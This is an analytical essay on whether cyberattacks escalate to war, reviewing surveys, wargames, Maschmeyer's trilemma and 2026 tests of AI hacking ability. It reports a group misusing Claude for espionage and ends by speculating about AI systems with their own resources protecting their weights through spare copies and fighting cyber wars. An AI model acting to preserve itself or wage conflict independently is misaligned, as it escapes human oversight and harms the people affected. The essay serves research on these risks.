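Repeated severe attacks could strengthen or weaken the convention. If hackers blacked out a city in winter and forty people died, a government that responded with sanctions would set a precedent for restraint, while one that bombed the hackers' headquarters would set a precedent for force. The public may also change its mind while its leaders hold back. After a third deadly blackout, people would readily see code as a weapon and might vote for someone who promised airstrikes.

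We can't tell from the experiments which is more likely, because Kreps and Schneider, Shandler and colleagues, and Sukin and Hedgecock all measured reactions to a single attack. Researchers could learn more by presenting the same respondents with a series of deadly attack scenarios and seeing whether the difference between their reactions to cyberattacks and to bombings shrinks.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments on nuclear weapons with nearly 3,000 Americans. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of dead American troops rose. Some who were appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians might still support it if the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. If mounting losses can weaken a norm as old as the one against using nuclear weapons, they could probably also weaken the newer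 reluctance to answer cyberattacks with armed force. The comparison is imperfect because governments regularly carry out airstrikes but not nuclear strikes, which should make the reluctance to answer a cyberattack with airstrikes easier to overcome.

Governments may not want the firebreak to be strong. Kreps and Schneider began by asking whether the United States could deter a cyberattack on its infrastructure by threatening military or even nuclear retaliation. They concluded that Americans would see a nuclear response as excessive, which makes the threat hard to believe. A rival may also read such reluctance as permission to attack, as Healey and Jervis worry. Schneider proposes two boundaries, a low one that lets the United States disrupt hackers without provoking violence and a higher one that deters attacks on its own cities. She admits that this raises a problem of hypocrisy, and it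 would work only if rivals recognised both boundaries. If the boundaries are conventions, everyone able to attack has to learn them, and we don't know whether AI systems would.

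## What players do with cyber weapons in crisis wargames

Wargames are about as close as researchers can get to watching a government decide whether to use a cyber weapon. Players can spend hours on one crisis, take roles such as head of state or defence minister, and have to agree on a plan with people who may think it reckless, whereas survey respondents answer alone, usually within minutes. But wargames vary widely. Some let players try anything they can think of, others give them a printed list of options, and many have no opponent who can react.

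### Officials who would not hack first

Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* (2018) reviewed six games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. The games brought together 150 to 200 American government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power. The enemy, the players and the seriousness of the crisis changed from game to game.

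In five of the six games, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to order a nuclear alert than a cyberattack, and they repeatedly said that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

The same players hardly reacted when the enemy hacked them. All six games included large enemy cyberattacks, the worst of which had "nuclear effects in allied countries". The organisers told players who was responsible, but no American team retaliated. One player explained, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically."

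Players held back because they expected a cyberattack to provoke the enemy, even though cyberattacks didn't provoke the players themselves. They may have thought the enemy was more easily provoked than they were, or they may never have compared the enemy's likely reaction with their own.

Schneider suggests several explanations. The United States is unusually exposed to hacking and unusually strong in other ways, so its officials have little reason to start a cyber exchange and can safely ignore one. If so, weaker states might behave differently. American officers may also have come to treat cyber weapons like nuclear ones, because the military command in charge of nuclear weapons used to oversee cyber operations too.

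Schneider attributes the lack of retaliation to emotion. In The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*, she says that victims first have to work out whether a failure was an accident or an attack, which gives them time to calm down. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Naval War College players knew who had attacked them. Her other suggestion, that a virtual attack doesn't trigger the instinctive fear that a physical one does, fits those games better.

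In the sixth game, one team leader decided to "escalate to dominate". The team launched early cyberattacks on domestic and military targets, then a large conventional offensive. Six games are too few to show how common such leaders are. But a real crisis may depend on only one or two leaders, so this exception matters even if such leaders are rare.

Benjamin Jensen and David Banks found similar caution in "Island Intercept", a game they describe on the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2018). Military officers and university students played the United States or China in a dispute over the South China Sea. The players often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Those on the Chinese side preferred to spy and wait. Jensen and Banks then gave a version of the crisis to 800 people online. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic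 escalation, and 18% chose offensive cyber operations.

Players were less cautious in a second game, "Netwar", about a struggle inside a weak and corrupt state. Those playing the government hacked its domestic opponents, and the opponents blackmailed the government by leaking its secrets. Players in the other games may have held back partly because a great power could retaliate with something much worse than a leak.

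### Whether a cyber option calms a crisis

These games can't show whether having cyber weapons makes leaders less likely to use force, as the off-ramp theory predicts, because they included no similar teams without cyber weapons. Valeriano and Jensen made that comparison with 400 people. They handed out packets, modelled on US National Security Council briefings, that described a crisis between two nuclear-armed rivals called Green and Purple. Just over half of the participants were students, 100 were in the military, and 40 worked on foreign policy in government.

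Valeriano and Jensen randomly divided the participants into four groups of 100, so the numbers below are also percentages of each group. Two groups had only the usual diplomatic, military and economic options, and two also had cyber options. In each pair, one group saw signs that the rival was using cyber operations in the crisis and the other did not. Participants then gave their initial preference.

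| Signs of rival cyber activity | Own cyber options | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 57 | 35 | 7 | 1 |
| No | No | 28 | 67 | 5 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 41 | 51 | 5 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 44 | 46 | 3 | 7 |

When the rival showed no cyber activity, 57% of people with cyber options preferred to de-escalate, compared with 28% of those without, a difference of 29 points. When the rival did show cyber activity, the figures were 41% and 44%, and that 3-point difference in the other direction could easily be chance. The gap between these two effects, which statisticians call an interaction, is 32 points, with a margin of error of about 19, so it is unlikely to be chance. Looking only at the overall figures (49% with cyber options, 36% without) would hide this gap and make it look as if cyber options calm crises in general.

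At most, then, the experiment supports the idea that cyber options can help avoid escalation when the rival seems inactive in cyberspace, which is when Valeriano and Jensen predicted substitution would be most common. But the most dangerous rivals hack each other all the time. In a crisis between the United States and China, both governments would probably see signs of cyber activity. When participants in the experiment saw such signs, having cyber options made no clear difference to what they wanted to do.

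The preferences also don't show that cyber options prevent escalation. Only 20 of the 400 people wanted to escalate, 12 with cyber options and 8 without. The groups differed mainly in how many people wanted to de-escalate rather than respond in proportion. Much of that difference comes from the group whose crisis had no cyber element, in which only 28 people wanted to de-escalate. It is hard to see why this group would be less conciliatory than people who were being hacked by their rival and couldn't hack back.

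A second measure is more favourable to the theory. Each participant chose up to three actions, which Valeriano and Jensen scored by how escalatory they were. About 30% of participants with cyber options had an above-average total score, compared with about 45% of those without, and the gap appeared whether or not the rival was active. The most common military substitution was to steal or misuse the personal data of the rival's soldiers instead of sending ships and aircraft to test its defences. A government that made that choice would at least avoid putting armed forces close together.

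Valeriano and Jensen also expected people who escalated by cyber means to combine them with other tools. Of the 17 people who escalated this way, 16 used at least two kinds of tool, but nearly everyone else did too, so this is only weak evidence for their prediction.

Jensen and Valeriano's earlier survey of Americans, Russians and Israelis, which used a very similar crisis and the same four combinations, casts doubt on the 57% figure. Across the three countries combined, when the rival showed no cyber activity, 47% of people with cyber options and 45% of those without wanted to de-escalate. When the rival did show cyber activity, the figures were 45% and 46%. The interaction is therefore about 3 points, compared with 32 in the smaller experiment. Officers and officials may think differently from the public, but more than half of the smaller experiment's 400 participants were students, so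 someone needs to repeat it before we rely on its largest effect.

Among people in the survey who wanted a proportional response, 243 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, and 158 did when they had them. The number choosing sanctions on individuals fell just as steeply, from 245 to 155. The cyber options may therefore have drawn people away from everything else on the list, rather than replacing force in particular.

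### Who decides what counts as de-escalation

Fischerkeller's more basic objection is that these experiments can't show whether a cyber operation would calm a crisis, because that depends on how the rival reacts and nobody played the rival. Participants said whether they wanted to de-escalate before they saw the possible responses, which the researchers had already labelled as de-escalatory, proportional or escalatory. If participants who wanted to calm the crisis chose a "de-escalatory" cyber operation, that showed only that they were willing to use it for that purpose.

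The exercise with 400 people seems to have followed the same order. If so, the gap between 57% and 28% arose before anyone had reviewed the approved actions. People may have known from their packets that they had cyber options, but they had not yet had to choose one. The action scores avoid this problem, but they depend entirely on the researchers' judgement of how escalatory each action is.

Fischerkeller also explains why a reversible cyberattack might embolden a rival. Suppose Green shuts down the computers at Purple's main port and makes clear that it can switch them back on. Supporters of off-ramps would say that Purple can now back down and get its port back. Fischerkeller, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining, thinks the attack mainly gives Green a way to back down. Purple may conclude that Green lacks the will to go further, and push harder. He thinks this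 is especially likely in a crisis over Taiwan, because Chinese leaders are said to see the United States as a declining power. His argument is plausible, but it is a deduction and has been tested no better than the theory he criticises.

The latest experiment in this series focuses more on players' actions than on their stated preferences. In *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures*, Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) again randomly varied whether a crisis between equally strong rivals had a cyber trigger and whether players had cyber options. Regardless of the trigger, players without cyber options took more conventional, escalatory actions than players with them, who used cyber operations instead.

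This makes it more likely that leaders will use a milder option if they have one, and that the benefit doesn't depend on the rival being inactive. It doesn't answer Fischerkeller's question about how the rival would react.

### Hacking the other side's nuclear weapons

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer gave players a far more dangerous cyber weapon. The 580 players competed in 115 teams, in places including Harvard, the Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience.

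Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power with an equally strong neighbour called "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State and takes over the region. In the second, it invades the rest of Our State and considers using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers varied two facts about the systems that carry nuclear launch orders. Teams with an "exploit" could hack Other State's system, with a high probability of preventing it from launching for an unknown time. Teams with a "vulnerability" learned that Other State could do the same to them. Each team had both, one or neither. The exploit and the vulnerability were described in almost identical words, so the wording would not explain why players treated one as more certain than the other, if they did.

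| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

The teams with only a vulnerability never used nuclear weapons, and in the second scenario they were the least likely to put them on alert. If the fear of losing nuclear weapons makes governments fire them first, these teams should have been the most dangerous. Instead, 60% of their players in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought the vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that the weapons would work if they gave the order.

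About ten teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. With so few teams, the difference between 21% and 11% could be chance, but it would be surprising if chance alone explained why no team without an exploit used nuclear weapons.

The exploit seems to have encouraged physical attacks as well. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty of them discussed using the exploit for this, and another 19 combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes or special forces. Only four planned such attacks without hacking. If the exploit might soon stop working, a team has a reason to bomb the enemy's missiles while they can't be launched.

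Schneider and her co-authors attribute much of this to overconfidence. Some of the confidence was reasonable, because they had told the teams with an exploit that it would probably work. But about 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario, even though they had no information that such an attack was possible, and some relied on it heavily.

Their own vulnerability restrained some teams, but only while the stakes were fairly low. In the first scenario, 45% of teams with an exploit but no vulnerability used the exploit, about twice the share among teams with both. In the second scenario, where the stakes were higher, 92% of teams with both used it. This fits Healey and Jervis's view that cyber restraint weakens as war approaches. Some players said they had attacked because they were vulnerable and wanted to prevent a nuclear strike.

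Vulnerable teams also created a danger that the figures for nuclear use don't capture. To make sure they could still retaliate if hackers cut off their orders, many gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or handed the decision to an automatic system. One team told its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons either to a nuclear attack or to a successful attack on the command system alone, and planned to inform Other State. Under those orders, a cyberattack that killed nobody would have started a nuclear war. Acton had predicted that a cyber threat might lead to this kind of pre-delegation. A government could therefore be reluctant to fire its weapons and still make an accidental launch more likely.

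The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, so the percentages aren't forecasts. Because nobody played Other State, the game didn't test how a government would react if it discovered it could no longer launch its missiles. Many players chose the exploit because they considered it less escalatory than other options, partly because it was covert, but Other State might have seen it as the first stage of a nuclear attack.

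### Watching a threat change a decision

Deterrence is hard to study because, when no attack follows a threat, the threatened side may have been deterred or may never have planned to attack. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a wargame called Tantalus that separates the two possibilities.

In the game described in Sandia's *Researchers develop a tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*, three players each lead a country and try to build up its mining, infrastructure and manufacturing while holding off the others. A game lasts 12 to 18 rounds, each with four phases. In one phase, a player might plan a cyberattack on a rival's factories. In the next, the player receives any threats the others have made and, if one covers the planned attack, can change the plan before the round is played out. If the player decides to invest in their own mines instead, the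 researchers have a record of both the planned attack and the decision to drop it.

In 394 games with 1,090 players, Booth and Reddie found that threats were about as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional attack. But players threatened retaliation much less often when they faced a possible cyberattack. Threats of cyber retaliation were less effective than nuclear threats.

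Booth and Reddie think players saw cyberattacks as inevitable and so neglected threats that would have deterred them. They suggest that governments make the same mistake. *Wargames as Data*, an earlier report on the project, suggested another reason not to make threats, which is that threatening to use a cyber capability may reveal it. That could explain why players made few cyber threats, but not why they rarely threatened to retaliate for cyberattacks in other ways.

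The game's rules may explain more. *Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space* (Kelvin, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) describes an early design in which players had to spend resources to make a threat. The effects of cyberattacks varied more than those of other attacks, and some were negligible. The game also sometimes hid the attacker's identity for several rounds. If the final version kept these rules, players had good reason to use their threats to deter attacks that would certainly hurt them and that they could punish at once.

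This also makes it risky to conclude that more threats would work equally well. Players chose when to threaten, and if they did so mainly when a cyberattack looked serious and the attacker looked easy to deter, the threats they didn't make might have failed more often. Researchers could test this by assigning threats at random. They could also repeat the game with officials, since Sandia released it to the public and most players were probably not people who make such decisions.

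### Fear of escalation and indifference to hacking

The Naval War College players thought a cyberattack might lead to nuclear war, but many players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* attacked a nuclear command system because they thought it was the less escalatory choice. The situations they faced explain some of the difference. The Naval War College players mostly refused to hack before fighting began, while most players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* used their cyber exploit after an invasion, when a nuclear strike seemed close and the alternatives included air strikes.

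The situation is only part of the explanation. Even in the milder first scenario, when most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, about 40% included cyberattacks on military targets in their plans. These players were a more varied group, played later, and chose from a list of sixteen actions that included cyberattacks. Any of these differences could have made cyberattacks seem more normal.

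Schneider saw two kinds of restraint in the wargames at the Naval War College. Players who didn't hack first thought a cyberattack was dangerous because of how the enemy might respond, while those who didn't retaliate for one seem to have felt that it wasn't serious or real enough to fight over. Both kinds of restraint keep a crisis from escalating, but they fail under different conditions.

Fear of escalation should weaken once a war has begun, since there is less escalation left to avoid. It should also weaken when attackers believe nobody will discover them, or when their leader is willing to risk a war. All of this happened in at least one of the games. Indifference to hacking should persist under those conditions, but it may not persist if many people die.

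Wargames offer little evidence about that last possibility. CSIS (2025) ran a small set of games in which American intelligence agencies blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards with high confidence. At the end, the researchers asked players, "Are we at war?", and got mixed answers. The researchers expect that players would choose a strong military response only after many deaths, and would be more cautious against a rival as strong as China, but they present this as something for further games to test. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure* describes another game, in which players from private companies made nearly 50 requests for government help. Three of these asked for US military retaliation after major cyberattacks on the electricity and nuclear sectors. Companies may find it easier to ask for retaliation because they don't have to fight the resulting war, but these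 players were clearly not indifferent to the attacks.

Indifference to hacking may also weaken the fear of escalation. Healey and Jervis worry that a rival could take this indifference as permission to attack. Attacks might then become more harmful until one kills enough people to test whether victims really are indifferent.

Most of these games covered only one or two decisions, too few to show this happening. The main exception is Tantalus, whose players attacked each other over a dozen or more rounds and appear to have come to accept cyberattacks as inevitable.

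## Whether cyberattacks stayed limited because they were hard to carry out

No known cyberattack has come close to killing large numbers of people, and there are two main explanations. Severe cyberattacks may be very hard to carry out, in which case the past record is a poor guide to what will happen when AI makes them easier. Or the states that could carry them out may have chosen not to, and they might keep making that choice even when the attacks become easier.

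Which explanation of attackers' behavior is right also affects what we should expect from victims. If attacks stayed fairly mild only because worse ones were hard to carry out, we can't use victims' past restraint to predict how they would respond to the worse attacks that might follow.

### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the security researcher Lennart Maschmeyer makes the best-known argument that cyberattacks stayed limited because they were hard to carry out. He compares hackers to a saboteur who takes a job in an enemy factory. The saboteur uses the factory's own machines to do damage, so he has to learn how they work, and he usually fails if anyone discovers him first.

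Maschmeyer judges an operation by its speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on the time from the start of preparations to the effect. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the victim's systems and the consequences of the attack. Improving one of the three tends to worsen the other two, and Maschmeyer argues that an attacker can maximise two at most. Stuxnet, for instance, was destructive and precise but took about five years to develop.

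Hackers who hurry have less control over an attack, because they learn less about the target and make more mistakes. In 2014 Ukraine called a presidential election at short notice, and hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had only two or three months to prepare an attack on the election commission. They disrupted its computers four days before the vote. But they had overlooked the commission's backups, and staff restored the system within about 20 hours.

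More intense cyberattacks take longer to prepare and are harder to control. Attackers need more time to understand machines that can do serious physical harm, and each additional victim makes discovery more likely. The Russian group Sandworm prepared for 19 months before it cut off power to 230,000 people in western Ukraine in December 2015. Engineers switched to manual control and restored the supply within six hours. Sandworm's next attack on the grid, in Kyiv a year later, took 31 months to develop and could in theory have done lasting damage. A technical error prevented that, and power returned in 75 minutes.

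Hackers who want to spare bystanders have to prepare more carefully and hit fewer targets, so their attacks take longer and are less intense. NotPetya, which Sandworm developed in six months, disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine and cut the country's 2017 GDP by about 0.5%, but it also spread to 65 countries, including Russia. The group then spent twelve months on a successor, BadRabbit, with reversible damage and limited spread. BadRabbit hit only about 200 targets and achieved nothing that Maschmeyer could measure.

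These cases mostly fit the theory, but there are only five, all from one conflict, and Sandworm carried out four of them. Some also have other explanations. Power returned quickly in Kyiv partly because the operators had learned from the previous year's attack. BadRabbit is odd evidence of better control, since 65% of its victims were in Russia.

NotPetya also suggests that the trilemma restrains governments that care where the damage ends up much more than those that don't. A government willing to lose control of an attack can have both speed and intensity. Maschmeyer counts the later sanctions and criminal charges against Russian officers as downsides of losing control, but they were mild enough that another government might accept them.

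### Whether states could have done worse

Maschmeyer thinks the trilemma explains the low intensity of cyber conflict better than the tacit limits that persistence theorists describe. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, Healey (2022) accepts that hackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control, but points out that American bomber commanders in the Second World War did too. Allied bombers still destroyed German cities, so trade-offs alone can't explain why cyberattacks have done so little damage. The trade-offs would have to be much harsher for hackers, which is plausible but hard to establish from five cases.

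Healey thinks cyberattacks stayed limited because states "haven't been willing to play for higher stakes". He thought Russia might take bigger risks once it had invaded Ukraine and its leaders had begun to fear for their regime. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations become less effective, and so less attractive, as a state's goals become more important and urgent. A desperate government would turn to other weapons. The war has fitted Maschmeyer's view better so far, because missiles have done far more damage to Ukraine's power grid than hackers have.

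Cases where attackers could have done more damage but didn't are better evidence that they held back by choice. According to Healey, Russia's SolarWinds intrusion gave it access to 18,000 organisations, and it exploited little more than a hundred of them. He suggests that Russia could have disrupted all the infected systems at once, perhaps just after a speech by Putin warning the United States to back down. Russia used its access to spy instead, perhaps because the intelligence was worth more.

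Iran's petrol stations are a second example. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, report that hackers they link to Israel disabled about 80% of the country's roughly 4,300 stations in October 2021. The hackers disabled about 70% of the stations in December 2023, although Iran had had two years to protect them. The hackers said they could have disabled every station but chose not to. Hackers' claims about their own abilities are weak evidence, but this one is more believable because they had disabled most of the stations twice.

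Iran's hackers had poor results against Israel in 2026, probably more because they hadn't prepared access in advance than because they held back. Difficulty therefore seems to have limited weaker attackers more than the strongest ones, which could often have done more than they did. But even the strongest have never shown that they could black out a large country for weeks, so the absence of such an attack shouldn't be counted as restraint.

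### The argument that AI removes the limits

Bahrami and Chang, the paper's lead authors, work on AI security at the companies Dreadnode and Cisco. They argue that the trilemma comes from the limits of human teams, not from any permanent feature of networks. A human team can study only a few targets at a time, and it loses much of that work if a victim discovers the intruders or changes its systems. An AI system could prepare operations against many targets at once, adapt when they change and quickly replace whatever it loses. It could then act fast and do a lot of damage without giving up as much control.

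Bahrami and colleagues have good evidence that AI can do parts of this work. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37% a year earlier. They also fixed 68% of the planted flaws, which is at least as encouraging for defenders. A Chinese group used Anthropic's Claude in almost every phase of a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telephone companies and government databases, apparently to collect intelligence.

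There is little evidence that AI has changed what a whole campaign can achieve. The closest example Bahrami and colleagues offer is Israel, but much of what they say about its use of AI concerns processing intelligence and choosing bombing targets. The first attack on Iran's petrol stations came a year before the release of ChatGPT, so human hackers could evidently do a great deal without today's models. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that there is no complete public example of a strategic cyber campaign that relied on AI, and they leave open whether AI will break the trilemma or only ease it.

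### When attacks outpace repairs

Bahrami and colleagues argue that although damage from cyberattacks is usually temporary, it becomes permanent in practice if attackers cause new damage faster than the victim can repair the old. They call the two rates the "velocity of attack" and the "velocity of recovery", and say that comparing them would let analysts measure cyberattacks against bombing. They don't work through any numbers.

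Suppose a country has 1,000 water plants. Attackers disable *A* working plants a day, and engineers can restore up to *R* a day. If *A* is larger than *R*, the number out of service after *t* days is

(*A* − *R*) × *t*

| Plants disabled per day (*A*) | Plants engineers can restore per day (*R*) | Out of service after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | None, apart from those awaiting same-day repair |
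| 15 | 12 | 90 |
| 30 | 24 | 180 |
| 40 | 12 | 840 |

A modest increase, from 10 attacks a day to 15, turns a nuisance into a growing water shortage. The third row doubles both rates from the second row, as might happen if AI helped attackers and engineers equally, and the backlog also doubles. Equal help for both sides could therefore still make the shortage worse.

The example assumes that attackers can disable a plant again after engineers have restored it. Suppose instead that the attackers know of only one weakness, and each repair removes it from the plant. At 15 attacks and 12 repairs a day, they would run out of targets on day 67, with about 200 plants out of service, and the last plant would be working again by about day 84. To keep the water off for longer, they would have to keep finding new weaknesses, which Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to make routine.

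Services can also be restored before the software is repaired. In western Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored about 30 substations in six hours without first removing the hackers from their computers. They were working the equipment by hand, so the hackers could not switch it off again remotely. A country that has removed its manual controls would not have that protection.

A slow campaign is much more dangerous if it causes physical damage, because the damage can build up faster than it is repaired. The largest transformers on a power grid take between 18 months and three years to replace. If attackers destroyed one a month and each took two years to replace, 24 would eventually be out of service at the same time. A 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory showed that a cyberattack can destroy heavy machinery, but the test was specially prepared and involved only one 27-ton generator.

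### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The outcome of the example depends on which rate AI raises more. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have an advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about what makes cyber conflict distinctive. Lohn then considered how each might change at five levels of AI progress, and found 44 expected effects but no single answer about which side gains.

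Bahrami and colleagues think attackers gain more for now, partly because an attacker needs only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders have to protect everything and follow more rules. Lohn lists similar arguments, but also some that favour defenders. Defenders decide how their networks are laid out and can watch what happens on them. An attacker may also have to get through several layers of defence, so one success is often not enough.

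Lohn also explains that an "advantage" can refer to the resources an attack takes, how much damage it does, how tempting it is or how well it coerces a rival. AI could affect these differently. If it made both break-ins and recovery easier, attacks would be more common but each would do less harm. That might be safer than the present or more dangerous, depending on whether governments react more to the number of attacks or to the worst one. Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, and they predate the much more capable models of 2026.

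Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects attackers to benefit from AI before defenders do. He compares this to the years from 1999 to 2004, when self-spreading programs caused an estimated $250 billion of losses in today's money. One of them, SQL Slammer, infected nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet in under ten minutes. The people who wrote these programs needed little skill at deception because so many computers shared the same flaws. Security improved after Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for two months to retrain its engineers.

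Healey thinks AI is bringing those conditions back by finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. He now puts the time from the announcement of a flaw to the first confirmed attack using it at three hours, down from about ten months five years ago. In his article on Lindsay, he put it at 2.6 days. If each organisation had the same chance of installing a fix on any given day, the 243-day average would leave about 88% of them still exposed after a month.

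Eventually, AI may find and fix most of the flaws in old software, and a few large companies may be able to protect everyone who uses their services. Healey calls this an "AI-cyberdefense umbrella" and considers it speculative. Even if it works, he expects it to leave out much industrial equipment, many medical devices and some weapons. Most countries would also have to trust American or Chinese companies with their defence, which would be hard to accept in a crisis with either power.

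Healey agrees with Maschmeyer that long, secret operations against well-defended targets will remain difficult. If both are right, AI will help most with fast, widespread attacks, the kind attackers control least. Attacks like NotPetya would then become more common in the near future, before governments had a precise weapon they could rely on. Maschmeyer expected AI to improve attackers' control over large operations but also to help defenders detect them, so he thought the trilemma would remain relevant.

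### What the 2026 tests measured

AI models improved quickly at hacking during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests them on simulated networks. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported the institute's February estimate that the length of security tasks AI could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Newer models then beat that trend.

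AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test, using a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not planted any way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated fault stopped its last one. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model took five hours, and AISI put its median cost at $168.

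The models worked far faster than Sandworm, which needed months or years, although Sandworm had to learn how to operate a power grid and the models only had to take over a company's computers. The test is weaker evidence about control, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. In Maschmeyer's theory, speed and intensity reduce control in large part because of the risk of discovery, so the trilemma hardly applies to an attacker that no one is trying to catch.

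Real products have also proved harder to break into than the simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 39% of the attempts the company classed as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

The year's most striking result for defenders came in October, when Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs share. One of these proofs establishes that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, whereas an ordinary test tries only some of those inputs. Anthropic's article on the project, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), compares this with the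 20 person-years that experts needed to verify seL4, the core of a single operating system. In some cases Claude found and fixed bugs before it could prove anything.

A proof protects only against the failure it describes. It doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a password, or protect a hospital that still runs the old version of the software. And 123 libraries are a small part of the code that a modern country depends on. Still, attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been removed, however capable they become, whereas a better system for detecting attacks may help only until they learn to avoid it.

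Neither result shows how a conflict would go between two powers that both use such models. The institute tested an attacker without a defender, and the proofs concern software that no one was attacking at the time. No public test has reproduced the conditions of a real conflict, in which each side would be searching its networks for intruders, repairing damage and perhaps disrupting the other side's attackers while the other side adapted.

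Reports of actual attacks are only slightly more informative. In early November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Software makers were fixing those flaws very quickly, and the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far AI seems to have done most harm to organisations that had neglected basic precautions, which fits Healey's forecast better than the idea that AI is a strategic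 weapon.

### What easier attacks would change

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but won't fundamentally change their goals. If attacks have been mild because attackers wanted them mild, AI should lead to more attacks that are similarly mild.

However, what governments want depends partly on what they think will work. A president may reject a plan to shut down a rival's power grid because the attack would probably fail, because it might spread to friendly countries, or because the rival would retaliate. Outsiders would see restraint in all three cases. AI could weaken the first two reasons within a few years, even if people still made every decision. The fear of retaliation should last longer, and would grow if the rival's hackers improved too.

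*Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives some idea of how much the difficulty of cyberattacks matters, because its wargames provided some teams with a cyberattack that would probably work. Many of those teams still chose not to use it in the milder scenario, but very few held back after an invasion.

Weaker states and groups may change their behaviour sooner than great powers, because difficulty has done more to hold them back. The NCSC already attributes the falling cost of attacks partly to cheap, capable models that anyone can download. A great power that has spent years building access to its rivals' networks gains less from such a model than a government that had no access. The great power also has more to lose if a rival with few computers to protect uses such a model against it.

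## Whether a cyber-only war between AI actors would stay contained

No two AI actors have fought a war, so any forecast of one has to rely on how people and governments have behaved, a handful of simulations in which language models played national leaders, and a good deal of conjecture. The forecast also depends on who is fighting. An AI actor can be a state that relies on AI systems, with citizens, territory and perhaps nuclear weapons. It can also be an AI system with its own resources, which might have little to defend except the computers it runs on and its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

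### Which causes of restraint would carry over

Limited harm looks the least likely to carry over to conflict between AI actors. Lohn notes that many people describe the effects of past cyberattacks as small and reversible, but the victims were governments and companies that still existed when their computers went down. An AI system that loses its computers stops working, and if the attackers also delete every copy of its weights, it can't be restored. Spare copies would help a lot, because weights are only a large file, and a system with copies in ten countries could survive losing nine. Secretly altering the weights might be worse than deleting them, because the system could copy the damaged version into its backups without noticing that its judgement had changed. All of this is conjecture. It extends Acton's argument that a state is most dangerous when it fears losing the weapons it depends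 on, which is itself mostly deduction.

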